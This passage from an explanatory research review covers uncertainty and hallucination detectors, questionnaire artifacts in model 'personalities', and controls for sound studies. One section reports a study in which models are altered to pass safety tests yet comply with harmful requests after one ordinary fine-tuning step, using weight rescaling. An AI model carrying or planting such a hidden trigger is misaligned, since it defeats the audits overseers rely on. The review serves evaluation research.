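Changing the language lowered the AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, although the questions were the same. The loss was small for Phi-4-mini, but SILMA's detector did worse than guessing in both directions. The direction mattered for Aya, whose English detector kept most of its accuracy on Arabic, whereas its Arabic detector fell to 0.573 on English.

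To get these results, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately in each language, because Arabic token probabilities are generally lower and more spread out. A user would therefore still need a batch of unlabelled responses in the new language before scoring any one of them.

For four models, a detector trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to HalluScore's harder and more ambiguous questions, but a shortage of truthful answers may matter more. Judging from the published F1 scores, only nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers and 12 of Aya's were truthful, so a detector trained on HalluScore has few truthful answers to learn from. With only nine truthful answers in the test, Phi-4-mini's AUROC also has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, as large as the apparent gain from training on TruthfulQA.

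When the team trained detectors on one type of feature at a time, hidden states gave the best results in most settings, and token probabilities gave the least consistent results. This favours an operator who can read activations. However, the probability features used only two values from each distribution, so an observer with the full distributions might do better than this comparison suggests.

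### Signals that change direction between models

The separation can differ even between models from the same family. On MATH, the highest entropy in a response separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.92 in Qwen3 4B and 0.54 in Qwen3 8B. For the sum of the entropies, the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.60. The gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks in this comparison. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro do not know which properties of a model determine how well the method works, so a user can't yet predict how well it will work on a given model without labelled examples.

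Sometimes the signal is strong but reverses from one model to another. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, compared Qwen3 models with one of the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. On every benchmark, absolute confidence and entropy had opposite relationships to performance in the Qwen3 models and the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's small model is built on a Qwen model, so the reversal probably comes more from training than from the network's design.

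Their alternative, TokenProbe, compares each token with the rest of its own response. It subtracts the response's mean logprob from each token's logprob, divides by the standard deviation, and gives the share of tokens with a positive result. For logprobs of −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 and −2.0, the mean is −0.6 and three of the four tokens lie above it, so the score is 0.75. Doubling all four logprobs doubles the mean surprisal but leaves the score at 0.75. A model that is generally less confident than another can therefore have the same score.

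In each model tested, responses with higher scores were more often correct. In Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the lowest-scoring quarter of responses to 92.9% in the highest. Average response length also fell from 10,555 tokens to 4,524, so the score may partly reflect how hard each problem was.

TokenProbe's score is also very stable. When Zeng and colleagues changed the length limit and temperature for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score stayed between 0.780 and 0.782 while accuracy ranged from 36.8% to 46.5%. This stability makes the score a poor measure of accuracy, but it could help recognise the model. Retraining can still affect the score. After some fine-tuning, the relationship between confidence and correctness reversed, because a model stuck in a loop assigns high probability to its own repetitions.

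A reversal can occur even when the weights are the same. Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, depending on a setting in the chat template. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the two modes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher logprobs were more likely to be correct with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

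The setting also affects observers who see only text and use disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of uncertainty. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem matched rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model. It rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. An auditor who calibrates a detector in one mode therefore has to check its direction again in the other.

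### When the questionnaire creates the profile

Another way to test a profile is to keep the model the same and change the measurement. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) did this with 56 models and 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

Good personality questionnaires contain pairs of opposites. Someone prone to anxiety should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". If a model answers 4 to both on a scale from 1 to 5, the first statement alone suggests an anxious character and the second a calm one. Meyer and colleagues separate the trait from the habit of choosing high or low numbers:

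trait = 3 + ½(F − R)

bias = ½(F + R) − 3

F is the average answer to statements that indicate the trait, R is the average answer to statements that indicate its opposite, and 3 is the midpoint of the scale. The model that always answers 4 has a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of +1.

F and R should be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models. The share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, this share was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models answered every statement with the same number.

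These percentages concern differences between models, so they would be high even if all models shared a strong trait. But the estimated traits mostly lay near the midpoint, which is evidence against a strong shared trait. The more capable commercial models were less biased on average than the open ones, but still clearly more biased than people.

High consistency within a questionnaire, normally a sign of quality, was misleading here. The models' answers correlated strongly with each other when nearly all statements pointed the same way (0.61 on average) and hardly at all when half were reversed. Across the 29 tests, the correlation between the share of reversed items and this consistency was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. The pattern persisted when Meyer and colleagues read the open models' logits instead of their generated answers, so better access doesn't remove the problem.

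The results do not rule out stable dispositions in models, because many of the questions assume a body or a social life, for example by asking about parties, and tests designed for models might work better. Each model's bias was also fairly stable within a type of test, so the answers were not random. This fits with *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which found stable, model-specific information in repeated questionnaires, though it identified models less well across languages. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, but cautions that stable responses need not reflect stable internal states. An auditor can use a model's habit of choosing 4 to recognise the model, but should not treat that habit as a sign of anxiety.

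### Which inference-time readings share the fault

Many readings of logprobs and activations mix the quantity of interest with a fixed tendency of the model. A test cannot separate the two if all its items would push the reading in the same direction.

| Reading | Habit it may include | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between YES and NO | Preference for YES | Equal numbers of true and false statements, with the answer words swapped in half of them |
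| Self-rating from 0 to 9 | Preference for certain digits | Ask about the opposite state as well |
| Scores for compliance and refusal words | General tendency to use the listed words | Compare with harmless requests in the same format |
| Mean entropy | Calibration and tokenizer | Have the same model read the same text under two conditions |
| Persona vector | Effects of being told to act in any particular way | Check that unrelated role prompts do not raise the score |

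In the logic test, the smallest model's preference for YES made its answers less accurate but did not lower the AUROC of its margin. However, the same preference would distort any ranking of models by their average margin.

Self-ratings are closest to the questionnaires. In the experiment by Martorell and Bianchi, the ratings changed with the conversation and responded to steering, which a fixed preference for high digits could not explain. But if one model rated its happiness at 7.2 and another at 6.8, the gap could come entirely from how the two models use numbers. Asking both how sad they are would help, because the first model should give the lower rating if it is really happier and the higher one if it only favours high digits.

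### Models that match until the next update

Behavioural tests describe a model as it is now. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that such tests cannot guarantee how it will behave after further training. They call a model aligned if it gives none of a specified set of forbidden answers. They then ask whether it stays aligned after one training step on some data V:

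new weights = old weights − α · gradient of the loss on V

where α sets the size of the step. They show that for any set of forbidden answers and any data V, two models can give identical outputs on every possible prompt and still behave differently after this step. Unlimited testing through the outputs could never tell which of the two will stay aligned.

This is because networks with different weights can compute the same function but learn differently. For example, a network with two weights and output w₂ · w₁ · x always outputs x if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, or if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Suppose both versions are trained for one step to output 2 when x is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. In the first, both weights become 1.1, and the output is 1.21. In the second, w₁ becomes 10.01 and w₂ becomes 1.1, and the output is about 11.01.

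The proof applies the same idea to matrices. It replaces a product W₂W₁ with (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁), where A is an invertible matrix chosen so that one step on V produces a forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden this way grows with the width of the layer.

To test whether real language models can have this property, Bakman and colleagues trained two models to refuse harmful requests but to comply after one simulated step on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests they did not use in training.

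| Data for the one-step update | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, altered | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| GSM8K, maths problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

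Before the update, the altered Mistral looked safer than the original, but afterwards it answered nearly all the harmful requests. The effect mostly disappeared when the update used maths problems, so whoever plants the behaviour needs a fair idea of what the next training data will look like. At a tenth of the step size used here, the method failed to produce a model that was safe before the update and unsafe after it.

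The argument assumes that the model has more parameters than it needs, which is true of large networks in general. It also assumes that someone set the weights with the later update in mind, or that training happened to produce such weights. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training does. Finally, the update must change the weights, so the theorem does not cast doubt on a test of a model whose weights will stay fixed.

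In the experiments, the two models also differed before the update. For example, the altered Llama was slightly less accurate on trivia questions (0.549 against 0.588). It passed the safety benchmarks. A sensitive comparison of its logprobs with the original's might well have shown that someone had altered it, but not what would happen after the next update.

### Does access to activations help?

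The theorem covers only observers who see a model's inputs and outputs, and Bakman and colleagues did not test detectors that read activations. Activations distinguish the networks in the two-weight example, because for an input of 1, the value between the two weights is 1 in the first network and 10 in the second. But a larger value isn't suspicious in itself, so the observer would know that the networks differ without knowing which one to distrust.

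An observer who reads only the hidden state after each layer might see no difference. An attention block contains two matrices that multiply together in the same way as w₁ and w₂. Making one ten times larger and the other ten times smaller leaves the hidden states unchanged for every prompt but changes how the block learns. Nobody has proved that this kind of rescaling is enough to hide a chosen forbidden answer, but it means the argument could still apply to an observer who can read the hidden states.

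Bakman and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires examining the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after the update. An operator could copy the model, apply the planned update and test the result. This requires gradients and retraining, so it goes beyond reading signals at inference time. An outside auditor without the weights can only repeat the tests after each update.

### Controls for a convincing study

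To show that a detector works on new tasks, researchers need to leave entire benchmarks out of the training data, not random responses from all of them. To show that it works on new models, they need to leave out entire models, and for new model families, entire families. They also have to choose the layer, threshold and direction of the score without looking at the test data. If they pick whichever direction works better on the test data, a reversed signal with an AUROC of 0.28 will appear in the results as 0.72.

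Length is the first baseline to check. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), the length of a correct solution correlated with problem difficulty at 0.54, compared with 0.14 for mean token entropy. In one case in Althoubi's experiments, length alone predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.965. A detector that reads activations should also beat simpler signals that don't require access to them. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses six: the highest entropy, the mean entropy, the mean entropy over the first 20 tokens, the lowest top-token probability, the average gap between the two most likely tokens, and mean surprisal. For free-form answers, the comparison should also include visible features such as formatting, which matched or beat a probe in experiments by Villuri and colleagues. The baselines need the same labelled examples as the detector, or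 the comparison may only measure the benefit of training.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is due to chance. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro generated Phi-3.5 Mini's answers to the same 500 maths problems three times, changing only the random seed, and the AUROC for the standard deviation of entropy ranged from 0.67 to 0.76. Many published methods differ from each other by less than that. Using few prompts also makes results less certain, as the wide confidence intervals in Messenger's test for altered safety training showed.

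Althoubi computed confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, because the eight answers to each problem are not independent. If a problem is easy, all eight tend to be correct. Althoubi also wrote down 16 numerical predictions before running the analyses that tested them, and five were wrong.

Studies that try many combinations have to correct for the number of attempts. Althoubi compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a plain majority vote, on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 14 of these would appear successful by chance. Althoubi found five, and none remained significant after correction.
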